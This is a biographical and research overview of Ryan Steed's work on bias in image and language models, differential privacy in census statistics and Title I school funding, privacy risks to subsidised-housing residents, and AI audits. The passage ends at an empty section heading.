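# Ryan Steed's career and research, 2017 to 2026

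## Undergraduate years and the bias studies with Aylin Caliskan, 2017 to 2022

Ryan Steed is an American researcher who measures how algorithmic systems behave, so that governments and companies can govern them better. He began by studying bias in image models as an undergraduate, then earned a doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his website, he has been a research scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), since August 2025.

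Steed left the North Carolina School of Science and Mathematics in 2017 and went on to George Washington University in Washington, DC. His student portfolio lists his subjects as economics and computer science, while his 2022 biography for Facebook Research calls the field computational economics. The software in the portfolio includes Hermes, a project of the Laboratory for Unconventional Conflict Analysis and Simulation that simulated strategic social interactions for commanders, researchers and teachers. It also includes a physics simulator for classrooms and Thisfits, an app for getting other people's opinions on an outfit, which had just over 130 test users. Steed was also Technology Fellow at the university's startup incubator.

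Steed came to the study of bias through Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist who joined George Washington University in July 2018 after a postdoc at Princeton and is now at the University of Washington. Caliskan's (2021) CV lists him as an undergraduate honours student under her supervision from October 2018, sixteen months before their first preprint. He won George Washington's Sigelman research award for the work. By January 2021, his affiliation on the same study was Carnegie Mellon.

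Their papers rely on a few ideas that recur throughout Steed's work. A model represents a word or picture as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers until items with something in common have similar embeddings, and researchers can then measure how similar two embeddings are. Developers often spend heavily to train a model on a large general dataset, then release it as a pre-trained model. Other people fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as recognising faces or screening job applicants. Many products can start from one pre-trained model, so a stereotype in its embeddings might reach all of them.

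Psychologists measure such associations in people with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which dates from 1998. A participant sorts words or pictures with two keys as fast as possible. Someone who links flowers with pleasantness sorts faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do, and the test measures that difference in speed. In 2017, Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the test to language models in a paper in *Science*, replacing reaction time with the distance between word embeddings. They found many of the same associations. For example, men's names were closer to words about careers, and women's names were closer to words about family.

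### First impressions of faces

Steed and Caliskan began with first impressions of faces, a narrower problem than stereotypes in general. People judge a stranger's trustworthiness or competence from the face in a fraction of a second, and these judgments are poor guides to character. In *Machines Learn Appearance Bias in Face Recognition*, posted on 13 February 2020, Steed and Caliskan (2020) examined whether standard face recognition software could learn to reproduce these judgments. The final version has almost the opposite title, *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive*. In it, Steed and Caliskan (2021) reported that the learned traits did not carry over to other faces.

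The data came from the psychologist Alexander Todorov and his colleagues. They had shown 75 Princeton undergraduates 300 computer-generated faces, all white, bald and expressionless, for less than a second each, and asked them to rate each face on a nine-point scale. They used the ratings to work out which changes in shape make a face look more trustworthy or more dominant, then applied those changes in different strengths to 75 other faces, producing 1,875 manipulated faces.

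Steed and Caliskan ran all the faces through FaceNet, a popular open-source model pre-trained on ten million celebrity photographs, to get an embedding of 128 numbers for each face. They then trained a random forest on the embeddings for each of six traits. Each forest averaged the predictions of a hundred simple decision trees.

They first mixed the two sets of faces together and predicted each tenth of the data from the other nine tenths. The correlation between predicted and target scores was 0.98 or 0.99 for every trait. They then trained the forests on the manipulated faces only and tested them on the 300 random ones. The correlation fell to 0.13 for trustworthiness, 0.17 for likeability, 0.25 for extroversion, 0.29 for competence and 0.30 for attractiveness, but only to 0.72 for dominance.

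There are two reasons to doubt the high figures. The target score for a manipulated face was the size of the change that Todorov's group had aimed for, so a forest could score well just by recovering their formula. Splitting the data randomly into tenths also leaves variants of the same face in both the training and the test data, which makes prediction easier. The students agreed with one another about the random faces roughly as much as about the manipulated ones, so noisy ratings do not explain the low figures.

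The February 2020 abstract already mentioned that predictions were better for manipulated faces, but presented this as a similarity to people, "just like a human subject". By January 2021 this difference had become the main finding.

A test on real faces gave a similar but less clear result. Earlier research had found that people who judge competence from photographs pick the winners of US elections more often than chance, 68.6% of the time for governors in 2006 and 72.4% for senators. Competence scores from Steed and Caliskan's model picked 45.7% of winners in races for governor and 67.9% in Senate races, and neither figure differed significantly from chance at the 95% level. Steed and Caliskan report no significant signal in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they report a weak one, a correlation of 0.21 between the difference in two candidates' predicted competence and the gap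 in their votes.

Steed and Caliskan's explanation is based on FaceNet's purpose, which is to tell people apart. When they plotted the embeddings, the variants of each face clustered together, however trustworthy or untrustworthy the manipulation had made them look. The embeddings therefore lacked most of the information about apparent trustworthiness that a random forest would need.

Steed and Caliskan argued that a model's failure to learn human first impressions makes the predictions of "employability" advertised by video-screening companies even more dubious. They left open whether the result would differ with a larger set of real faces, rated by people other than young and largely white Princeton students.

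### The Image Embedding Association Test

In their second study, *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020), Steed and Caliskan looked for stereotypes in the embeddings of models that learn from unlabeled pictures. Unlike the first study, this one used no human ratings as training data. They posted it in October 2020 and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in March 2021. NIST, Steed's later employer, partly funded both studies.

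Steed and Caliskan tested two models from 2020, both pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of internet photographs. OpenAI's iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel of a picture. Google's SimCLRv2 learned by matching altered copies of the same picture, such as one cropped and one blurred. They reused the original IATs' pictures where available. Where an IAT used words, they searched for pictures to represent them, such as a sunset for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant".

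Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) compares two sets of target pictures, X and Y, with two sets of attribute pictures, A and B. Say that X is flowers, Y insects, A pleasant things and B unpleasant things. Each target picture w first gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an orchid has an average similarity of 0.5 to the pleasant pictures and 0.3 to the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.2. The effect size then compares the two groups:

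d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that flowers lie closer to pleasantness than insects do. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The last step is a permutation test. The researcher pools the flowers and insects, splits the pool at random into two equal groups, recalculates the gap between them, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a larger gap than the real one. Steed and Caliskan counted a result as significant if p was below 0.1, a looser standard than the customary 0.05.

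These are Steed and Caliskan's results for all fifteen tests, with p in brackets:

| Test | Pictures per target group | iGPT: d (p) | SimCLRv2: d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Gender, career/family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Gender, science/liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| Black/White, weapons/tools | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
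| Same, modern objects | 6 | 0.88 (0.06) | 1.28 (0.01) |
| Arab-Muslim/other, pleasantness | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
| Skin tone, pleasantness | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| Weight, pleasantness | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| Black/White, pleasantness | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |
| Age, pleasantness | 6 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| Disability, pleasantness | 4 | −0.02 (0.53) | 0.38 (0.34) |
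| Sexuality, pleasantness | 9 | −0.03 (0.52) | 0.04 (0.47) |
| Religion, pleasantness | 7 | 0.37 (0.25) | 0.36 (0.26) |
| Asian American, foreignness | 6 | 0.25 (0.34) | 0.47 (0.21) |
| Native American, foreignness | 8 | −0.33 (0.73) | −0.19 (0.65) |

Eight of the fifteen human biases appear in at least one model. One is the preference for flowers, which was included as a check, and two others are versions of the weapons test, leaving six distinct social biases. The result on gender and science is fragile, because the overall difference between men and women in iGPT fell to zero when Steed and Caliskan used a new set of images with equal numbers of Black and White people.

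Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, even with the loose threshold of p below 0.1. Thirteen of the thirty calculations were significant, compared with about three expected if the embeddings held no associations. All eight biases are also significant at 0.05 in at least one model. Steed and Caliskan checked the false-alarm rate by shuffling the flower test's pictures 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the shuffled tests had p below 0.1, close to the expected 10%.

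The number of pictures is the bigger weakness. Twelve of the fifteen tests have only four to ten pictures in each target group, and a permutation test cannot show whether so few pictures are a fair sample. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021), which applied the iEAT to other models, warned that such a small selection could skew the results. Steed and Caliskan said they had kept the psychologists' own pictures to repeat the human tests exactly, and that adding more from a web search would bring in less typical ones. They attributed the missing effects to small samples and cautioned against treating them as proof that a model is free of bias. That is fair, but small samples also make the positive results less certain.

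The results for Black and White faces differed between sets of pictures. With six pictures per group, neither model gave a significant result, and both effects ran opposite to the human bias. A separate series of tests on combinations of race and gender used forty pictures per group, and in it iGPT's embeddings placed White people closer to pleasantness, with an effect of 1.16 and p below 0.001. That series also contains an error, since the January 2021 text calls the difference between White and Black women insignificant, while the table beside it gives an effect of 1.51, the largest in the series.

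Psychologists have argued for years about how well a person's IAT score predicts what that person does. Steed and Caliskan relied on the validity of the original IAT experiments and compared only the direction of their effects with the human ones, since reaction times and angles share no scale. They also treated agreement with the IAT as the evidence that the iEAT works, so doubts about the IAT also apply to the iEAT. It is safer to read the iEAT as measuring how a model arranges pictures, and to treat what the model then does with them as a separate question.

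Steed and Caliskan suggested that the associations came from the training photographs. If White people appear at weddings more often than Black people do, a model can link White people with pleasantness even though nobody has labelled the pictures. Steed and Caliskan did not test this by retraining a model on other data. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* did compare models trained on altered datasets and found similar bias scores, which suggested that such changes have only a small effect. But a much broader study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), ran similar tests on 131 models that combine images and text, and found that pre-training data predict the bias.

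Researchers have continued to use the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), though the two 2020 models are now outdated. Steed and Caliskan published the test's code and images, and *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) applied it to newer kinds of image model. The second paper stresses that the choice of layer from which a researcher takes the embeddings matters a good deal. Steed and Caliskan had already seen this in iGPT, whose middle layers showed the biases in the table, while its final layer showed very few. *I-CARE* (2026) uses the iEAT to track how associations shift when developers make an image generator unlearn something.

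### The completed portraits

Most of the press attention went to a side experiment. Because iGPT predicts pixels, it can complete a partial picture. Steed and Caliskan took ten artificial portraits, five of women and five of men, cropped them below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. A bikini or low-cut top appeared in 52.5% of the women's pictures (21 of 40). The men were shirtless or in low-cut tops in 7.5% of theirs, and wore a suit or other work clothes in 42.5%. They call this a qualitative case study, and ten portraits are too few to support a stronger claim.

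The first preprint used portraits of real people. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers show that computer vision algorithms pretrained on ImageNet exhibit multiple distressing biases*, one portrait was of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and six of the ten portraits had at least one completion with a bikini or low-cut top. Steed and Caliskan revised the paper twice in January 2021. The final text uses only faces of people who do not exist, "to avoid perpetuating any harm to real individuals", and prints only one example, a man in career clothes. This was a good reason for the change, because the original experiment had produced the kind of fake picture that the paper warned about.

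Headlines still named the congresswoman. Leow (2021), in *AI Places AOC In A Bikini After Being Shown A Cropped Photo Of Her*, linked the 53% figure to her, although in the final paper it applies to the artificial faces. MIT Technology Review's *An AI saw a cropped photo of AOC* (2021) also reported that SimCLR gave the same results as iGPT, but the table above shows different results for science, skin tone and weight. The article is more useful for the reaction of Deborah Raji, a facial recognition researcher who later became Steed's co-author. She said that critics had long concentrated on the labels people attach to images, and that this study shifted the focus to the choice of images.

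Steed drew a slightly different lesson, telling Vice that "there's no such thing as an unbiased dataset" and that developers should answer for what their systems produce instead of presenting more or better data as the cure. He still held this view in December 2022, when MIT Technology Review (2022) asked him about Lensa, an app that had turned a reporter's selfies into nude and sexualised avatars. "Someone has to choose the training data, decide to build the model," he said, adding that someone also decides whether to reduce the biases.

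### Advice to policymakers

On 26 September 2022, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published Caliskan and Steed's *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*, which set out what governments might do about these risks. As the title suggests, they did not expect anyone to build an unbiased model. They criticised the lack of a standard mechanism for recording when, where and how organisations use AI, which means harmful effects can outlast the model that caused them. The approaches they called promising included a list of unacceptable uses, extra checks like the draft EU AI Act's for high-risk products, and safety updates and recalls like those in other industries. They saw a large role for impact assessments and third-party audits, but added that audits "with a real expectation of accountability are rare".

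The Brookings article describes the evidence less accurately than the paper it is based on. It lists age among the biases in the model, although the age test was not significant for either model, and it mentions a preference for musical instruments over weapons that is not among the paper's fifteen tests. It also groups DALL-E 2, which the paper had not examined, with iGPT. More important for the policy argument, it moves from associations in embeddings to unfair decisions in hiring and policing, although the iEAT study had measured only pre-trained models. Whether a stereotype survives fine-tuning and changes a decision was still an open question for these image models. Steed had by then begun studying that question for language models at Carnegie Mellon.

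## The Carnegie Mellon doctorate: language models and privacy, 2020 to 2025

Steed earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, where his adviser was Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology and public policy. Meta's Facebook Research made him a fellow in 2022. He said then that he was studying the uses and effects of "privacy-preserving analytics", which draws statistics from data while limiting what anyone can learn about the people in it. On his website, Steed announced his successful defence on 9 May 2025 but did not give the dissertation's title.

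Three of his co-authors on a 2022 paper about language models worked at Oracle Labs. The paper lists Carnegie Mellon as his only affiliation and its acknowledgements mention no internship, so the collaboration is not evidence that he worked at Oracle. The Meta award was a fellowship, not an internship.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) turned to language models in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. In the title, "upstream" means before fine-tuning. They coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the claim that stereotypes learned in pre-training cause harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis holds, a developer could protect every product built on a pre-trained model by correcting that model once.

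They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, for two tasks that earlier researchers had shown to produce unfair results. In one, the model predicted a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. They measured bias after fine-tuning for each occupation. For surgeons, for example, they divided the share of she/her surgeons whom the model correctly identified by the share of he/him surgeons, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

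To measure bias before fine-tuning, they compared how likely the model thought "she" and "he" were in sentences such as "she is a surgeon":

bias = log(p_she ÷ π_she) − log(p_he ÷ π_he)

Here p is the pronoun's probability when the sentence names the occupation, and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. If naming "surgeon" lowers the probability of "she" from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises that of "he" from 0.5 to 0.6, the score is log(0.5) − log(1.2), or about −0.88. A negative score means that naming the occupation makes "he" more likely relative to "she".

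The other task was to spot toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A classifier might censor harmless comments because they mention a group, so the researchers tracked 50 terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". Before fine-tuning, they had the model fill in the blank in sentences about each group and used a separate classifier to score how negative the twenty most likely words were. After fine-tuning, they compared the rate of false alarms for comments containing each term with the overall rate. The paper's formula for this measure swaps toxic and harmless comments, but the text treats it as a rate of false alarms.

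They then altered the model before fine-tuning to see whether this changed its behaviour afterwards. They added random noise to its word embeddings, or skipped pre-training and started from random weights. For the occupation task they also used SentDebias, a method that finds the direction in which embeddings differ by gender and subtracts it from each one. They varied the strength of the subtraction, up to fifty times the standard setting.

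The biases after fine-tuning hardly changed. SentDebias reduced the pronoun bias as intended, yet the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a he/him surgeon as a she/her one. Across the 28 occupations, the biases after the strongest treatment had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the untreated model, and even without any pre-training the correlation was 0.93. The correlation was lower for toxic comments, at 0.64, because noise or a lack of pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias there, but the largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not shrink. The classifier without pre-training was also much less accurate, at 67.4% instead of 94.3%.

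Bias before and after fine-tuning did go together in the ordinary model, with correlations of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Taken alone, those figures look like evidence of transfer. Steed and colleagues proposed a common cause, since web text used for pre-training and web text used for fine-tuning contain many of the same stereotypes. They tested this with a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant:

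- **Occupations.** Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a rise of only 0.5% in the ratio of correct identifications. A 10% rise in the share of she/her biographies in an occupation went with a rise of 6.5%.
- **Toxic comments.** An increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment towards a group, which is one standard deviation, went with 3.7% more false alarms. A 10% rise in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group went with 6.3% more.

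The fine-tuning data mattered more in both tasks, but the result was less one-sided for toxic comments than for occupations. The comparison also depends on the step sizes, since one standard deviation of sentiment and a 10% change in a dataset have no common scale.

Attempts to repair the fine-tuning data showed that pre-training still mattered. Giving each occupation equal numbers of she/her and he/him biographies left the biases almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94. Deleting every comment that mentioned one of the identity terms also did little for the pre-trained model (0.93), but it removed the old pattern in the model without pre-training (0.09). The pre-trained classifier labelled the word "gay" as toxic even on its own. Steed and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from insults on the web during pre-training, and that cleaning the fine-tuning data therefore could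 not remove it.

The experiments therefore count against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm, but they do not rule out some transfer. They are also a reason for caution about embedding tests like the iEAT, since a better score after "debiasing" does not make the finished product safe. In the slides for their conference talk, Steed and colleagues recommended choosing data carefully at both stages.

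In an earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), Xisen Jin and colleagues found that an extra round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias can also reduce it in later tasks. This seems to conflict with Steed and colleagues' results, but they regarded the two findings as broadly consistent because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. The results probably differ because Jin's group trained the model further, while SentDebias only subtracts a direction from its embeddings.

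In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, repeated most of the experiments on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. They also found that changes before fine-tuning had little effect and that equalising the pronouns did not help. But removing the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to "he" and "she" reduced the pre-trained model's bias in every occupation. This suggests that the earlier repairs failed partly because they were too crude. The results do not support the paper's title, since deleting identity terms from the toxicity data again worked only without pre-training.

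Both studies used small models, English text and classification tasks. Many products now use a general model that follows written instructions and has not been fine-tuned on a labelled dataset for the task. Without that fine-tuning, there may be no later data to overwrite a stereotype, so the results should not reassure anyone about these products.

### Privacy noise and school funding

Most of Steed's other doctoral work concerned official statistics. US law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, but people can sometimes reconstruct them from enough published tables. For the 2020 census, the Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics. Critics feared that the noise would distort elections and the distribution of public money.

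Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. In the standard definition, which Zhu, Gillani and Van Hentenryck (2023) set out in *Impacts of Differential Privacy on Fostering more Racially and Ethnically Diverse Elementary Schools*, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record. A method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results R,

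Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in R]

Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A common way to achieve this for a simple count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is ten people. An error of ten hardly matters in a district with 30,000 poor children, but it is a third of the count in a district with 30.

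In a 2022 *Science* paper, *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Terrance Liu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Acquisti compared such noise with the errors that official figures already contain. They examined Title I, a federal programme that supports schools with many children from low-income families and distributed over $11.6 billion in 2021. The programme's four formulas all rely on the Census Bureau's estimates of how many children live in each school district and how many of them are poor (George Washington Institute of Public Policy, 2017).

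Thresholds make the formulas sensitive to small errors. To qualify for two of the four grants, a district needs at least ten eligible children, who must make up more than 5% of its children. A district with exactly ten can lose those grants if the count is one too low. Such cases seem rare. In a comparison of ordinary 2010 census data with a differentially private version, presented in a publication of the National Academies, 0.4% of districts lost eligibility under this rule and another 0.4% gained it.

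Nobody knows the true number of poor children, so Steed and his co-authors had to simulate the errors in the official estimates. They treated those estimates as correct and generated 1,000 alternative sets around them, with a spread based on the Bureau's figures for uncertainty. They ran each set through the formulas and added up the money that districts would lose compared with the official allocation. Then they repeated the simulation with privacy noise added.

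By this method, ordinary data error cost districts $1.058 billion, about 9% of the programme. Adding noise at ε = 0.1 raised the loss to $1.109 billion, so privacy protection accounted for about $51 million. The existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. The researchers applied differential privacy hypothetically, to the poverty estimates themselves, and did not measure the harm done by the 2020 census.

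The most technical objection appeared in the same journal. In a *Technical Comment* on the paper, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the simulation treats the error in two incompatible ways. The Bureau's estimates vary around the truth, so they should be more spread out than the true numbers. But the simulation drew possible true numbers around the estimates, which makes the true numbers the more spread out of the two. Both can hold only if there is no error at all. Cui and colleagues instead used two methods that pull each estimate towards a common baseline, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage:

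| Model of the data error | Lost to data error | Lost to data error and privacy noise | Increase due to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | $1.058 billion | $1.109 billion | 4.76% |
| Hudson-Berger shrinkage | $1.060 billion | $1.110 billion | 4.65% |
| Morris-Lysy shrinkage | $2.385 billion | $2.429 billion | 1.84% |

The loss from data error is therefore much less certain than the original figure implied, and may be more than twice as large. But the loss due to privacy stays between $44 million and $51 million, so the main comparison still holds and is stronger under the last model. In their published response, Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) called the proposal "a valuable improvement" and accepted that its assumption about the error was more realistic.

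A broader objection is that one funding programme may not represent other uses of the data. Zhu and colleagues simulated new school boundaries in 67 districts in Georgia and found that the changes could lower segregation less when privacy was stronger. Acquisti warned against over-generalising when he and Steed spoke to the trade publication Nextgov for *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022). He wanted researchers to examine the effects of differential privacy case by case.

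The paper also tested changes to Title I. According to Steed's published code, these included averaging the poverty estimates over several years, moving the eligibility thresholds, changing the total budget, and adding "hold harmless" rules, which limit how far a district's grant can fall each year. The paper concluded that policy reforms can reduce the unequal effects of both data error and privacy noise. Steed and Acquisti singled out multi-year averaging in the Nextgov interview because it makes the figures more stable. Steed argued that dealing with data error would also make stronger privacy protection easier to adopt.

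### Residents of subsidised housing

The Title I study measured the drawbacks of privacy protection, and in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing*, Steed, Qing and Wu (2024) examined what can happen without it. The idea came from the researcher danah boyd, who had described public housing residents' fear that answering the census fully could get them evicted. Some people leave children off the form for this reason, so weak privacy can also make the data less accurate.

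The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) suggests a standard of two people per bedroom. Steed and his co-authors showed that someone could use public figures from 2010 to find places where households exceeded it. They studied 10,224 census blocks containing 732,757 subsidised households. Blocks are the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes figures. For each block, they combined census tables on household size, age, race and ethnicity with HUD's figures on bedrooms. A computer then searched for an arrangement of households that fitted both sources and kept to the limit. If none existed, at least one household had to be over it. For example, if the census counted two households of four people in a block of twenty subsidised one-bedroom flats, both households would have to be over the limit.

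The search identified 1,004 blocks, or 9.8%, and took seconds per block on an ordinary laptop. Finding the household is a further step, in which an attacker reconstructs the likeliest households and matches them to a list of names and addresses. Steed and his co-authors tried this only on simulated people. They used the same simulation to compare differential privacy with swapping, the Bureau's main protection in 2010, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar ones nearby:

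| Protection | Blocks flagged | Flagged blocks that had a violation | Blocks with a violation that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,391 | 100% | 52% |
| Swapping 10% of households | 1,532 | 98% | 33% |
| Differential privacy, similar to 2020 | 6,703 | 56% | 84% |

Swapping hid some violations, but almost every block the attack flagged did have one. With differential privacy, the attack caught more violations only because it flagged two thirds of all blocks. Since 44.9% of the simulated blocks had a violation, flagging blocks at random would have been nearly as accurate.

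The protection was weaker for households with a combination of characteristics that no other household in their block shared. An attacker who already knew the number of bedrooms, whether a child was present and the householder's race or ethnicity guessed correctly about 63% of the time without protection and 37% with differential privacy. About 17% of these households were over the limit, so the attacker still learned a good deal despite the noise.

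Several assumptions probably make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. The simulated attacker has a perfect list of residents, while real lists and census answers contain mistakes. The Bureau keeps its 2010 swapping rate secret, so the 10% is a guess. Steed and his co-authors also noted that a landlord could probably learn more from security cameras. They shared early versions with the Bureau and HUD, kept the block-by-block results confidential and did not try to identify anyone in the real data.

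### The adoption of differential privacy

Steed also studied why organisations adopt these methods and how adoption might fail to improve privacy online. Steed and Acquisti (2023) presented this work, *Privacy-Preserving Analytics on the Ground*, at a privacy engineering conference in September 2023. One of their examples was Google's plan to replace the cookies that track people across websites while preserving targeted advertising. In August 2024 Steed presented his work on census privacy and on adoption at two gatherings of differential privacy researchers. OpenDP later described one of them, a workshop on matters beyond algorithms, on its website.

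The government has since moved away from the methods he compared. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" in the products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, the agencies must instead round or combine figures and withhold those that remain too risky to publish, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026). The Census Project (2026) reported in *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* that the Census Bureau's leaders take the ban to cover swapping as well as differential privacy.

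The housing study gives some reason for caution about the permitted methods, though it did not test rounding. The attack relied on figures that HUD, as far as Steed and his co-authors could tell, had protected only by combining households within each property and withholding properties with fewer than eleven. The Bureau plans to release a trial dataset for the 2030 census in mid-2027, according to the Federal Data Forum post *Census Bureau outlines how the new disclosure avoidance policy will affect its data products*.

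## Studies of AI audits with Deborah Raji and colleagues, 2024 to 2025

In their 2022 Brookings article, Caliskan and Steed complained that few audits of AI came with a real expectation of accountability. During his doctorate, Steed examined why in two papers with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Victor Ojewale and Briana Vecchione. One compares audits by academics, journalists, companies and others, and the other surveys the tools auditors use.

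An AI audit assesses an AI system in order to hold those responsible for it to account. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) also require auditors to work separately from the team that built the system and to compare a particular product, model or dataset with a stated expectation, such as a legal limit on discrimination. This definition excludes mathematical papers about fairness in general, but it includes Steed and Caliskan's study of iGPT because the model could stand in for similar commercial products, in which a reporter later found the same kind of problem.

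Auditors differ mainly in their ties to the company they audit. A company's own staff can audit a product they did not build. They generally see the whole system, but the company seldom publishes the results, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A company can also hire an outside firm, which may get good access but has a client to satisfy. Independent third parties, such as journalists, campaigners and most academics, have no contract with the company. They choose what to investigate and can publish what they find, but they often lack the company's data.

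Birhane and colleagues call both employees and hired firms "internal" auditors, and reserve "external" for people with no contract. Laws often use "independent" more loosely, which can be confusing. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires audits by "independent auditors" who are internal by this definition.

Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had commented on Steed and Caliskan's image study for MIT Technology Review. She later led a project on open-source audit tools at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Birhane worked at Mozilla and Trinity College Dublin, Ojewale at Brown University, and Vecchione at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Birhane is first author of the comparison of audits, Ojewale is first author of the tools paper, and Steed is second author of both. The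 analysis code for the tools paper is in Steed's GitHub account, which suggests that he did at least part of the data analysis. Its name there includes the initials of Raji's project, suggesting that the paper grew out of the Mozilla work.

### Which audits have consequences

For the comparison, the team searched computing conferences from 2018 to 2022 and collected 341 academic papers on audits. They read through the proceedings of smaller conferences and used keywords to search larger collections. Outside academia, they chose prominent organisations in each field and read their reports, websites and press coverage. They then noted the purpose, methods and consequences of the audits:

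| Who audits | Examples | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 conference papers | Often unclear; press coverage and some changes to systems |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | Lawsuits, action by regulators, changes to systems |
| Civil society | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Citizen Lab and four others | Court victories, bans and moratoriums |
| Government | UK Information Commissioner's Office, NIST | Fines from the Commissioner, voluntary standards from NIST |
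| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Withdrawn algorithms and disclosed contracts (Foxglove); otherwise unclear |
| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Some influence on policy (ORCAA); otherwise unclear |
| Companies' published audits | Reports for Google and Facebook | Changes in practice and promises of more |

Birhane and colleagues also divided the academic papers by subject. Most examined a product, model or algorithm, while others examined datasets. Fifteen looked at the wider setting of a system, for example by holding workshops with families affected by child welfare software. The rest were about auditing itself. The word "accountability" appeared in 14% of the abstracts about products and 9% of those about datasets, but in a third of those about wider settings, though that is only five of the 15. Counting words is a crude way to judge a paper's aims, but the low figures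 for products and datasets fit the team's impression that many academics treat an audit as finished once they have published it.

Journalists had the most impact in this comparison. Their investigations contributed, for instance, to a US Justice Department settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing ads. Civil society groups often went to court. In Idaho, the ACLU won an order stopping cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities, which the state had calculated with an algorithm. Both kinds of auditor usually named the organisation responsible and made specific demands. Birhane and colleagues concluded that such choices affect the outcome more than the details of the measurement do.

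Legal power matters too. The UK Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies that break data protection law, and fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. NIST, where Steed now works, has influenced policy with its guidance on AI risk but cannot enforce it.

An audit of HireVue shows how much can depend on the client. HireVue sells software for assessing job applicants. In their study of faces, Steed and Caliskan had criticised the "employability" scores that such software produces. HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy that specialises in measuring bias, to audit its assessments for graduates and others early in their careers. HireVue decided what the audit would cover and what to do about the results. It later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the US Federal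 Trade Commission. Critics said that HireVue had misrepresented ORCAA's analysis and that the audit was too general to support specific demands. It is therefore hard to tell whether the audit, the complaint or the bad publicity caused the changes.

The same difficulty affects the whole comparison, because the team compared a broad collection of academic papers with a small number of organisations outside academia, many of them chosen because they were prominent. Two famous newsrooms will probably have more successes than journalists in general. Some of the academic successes are also the team's work. Birhane had co-written the audit that led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a popular dataset, and Raji had studied the effects of publicly naming companies whose facial analysis software performed worse for some groups.

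Hired auditors may also look less effective than they are because their contracts keep much of the work confidential. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that impact is difficult to measure and counted press coverage as one form of it. Their advice to name a target and make specific demands is sensible, but their evidence consists of examples, and nobody has tested how much difference each choice makes.

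### The survey of audit tools

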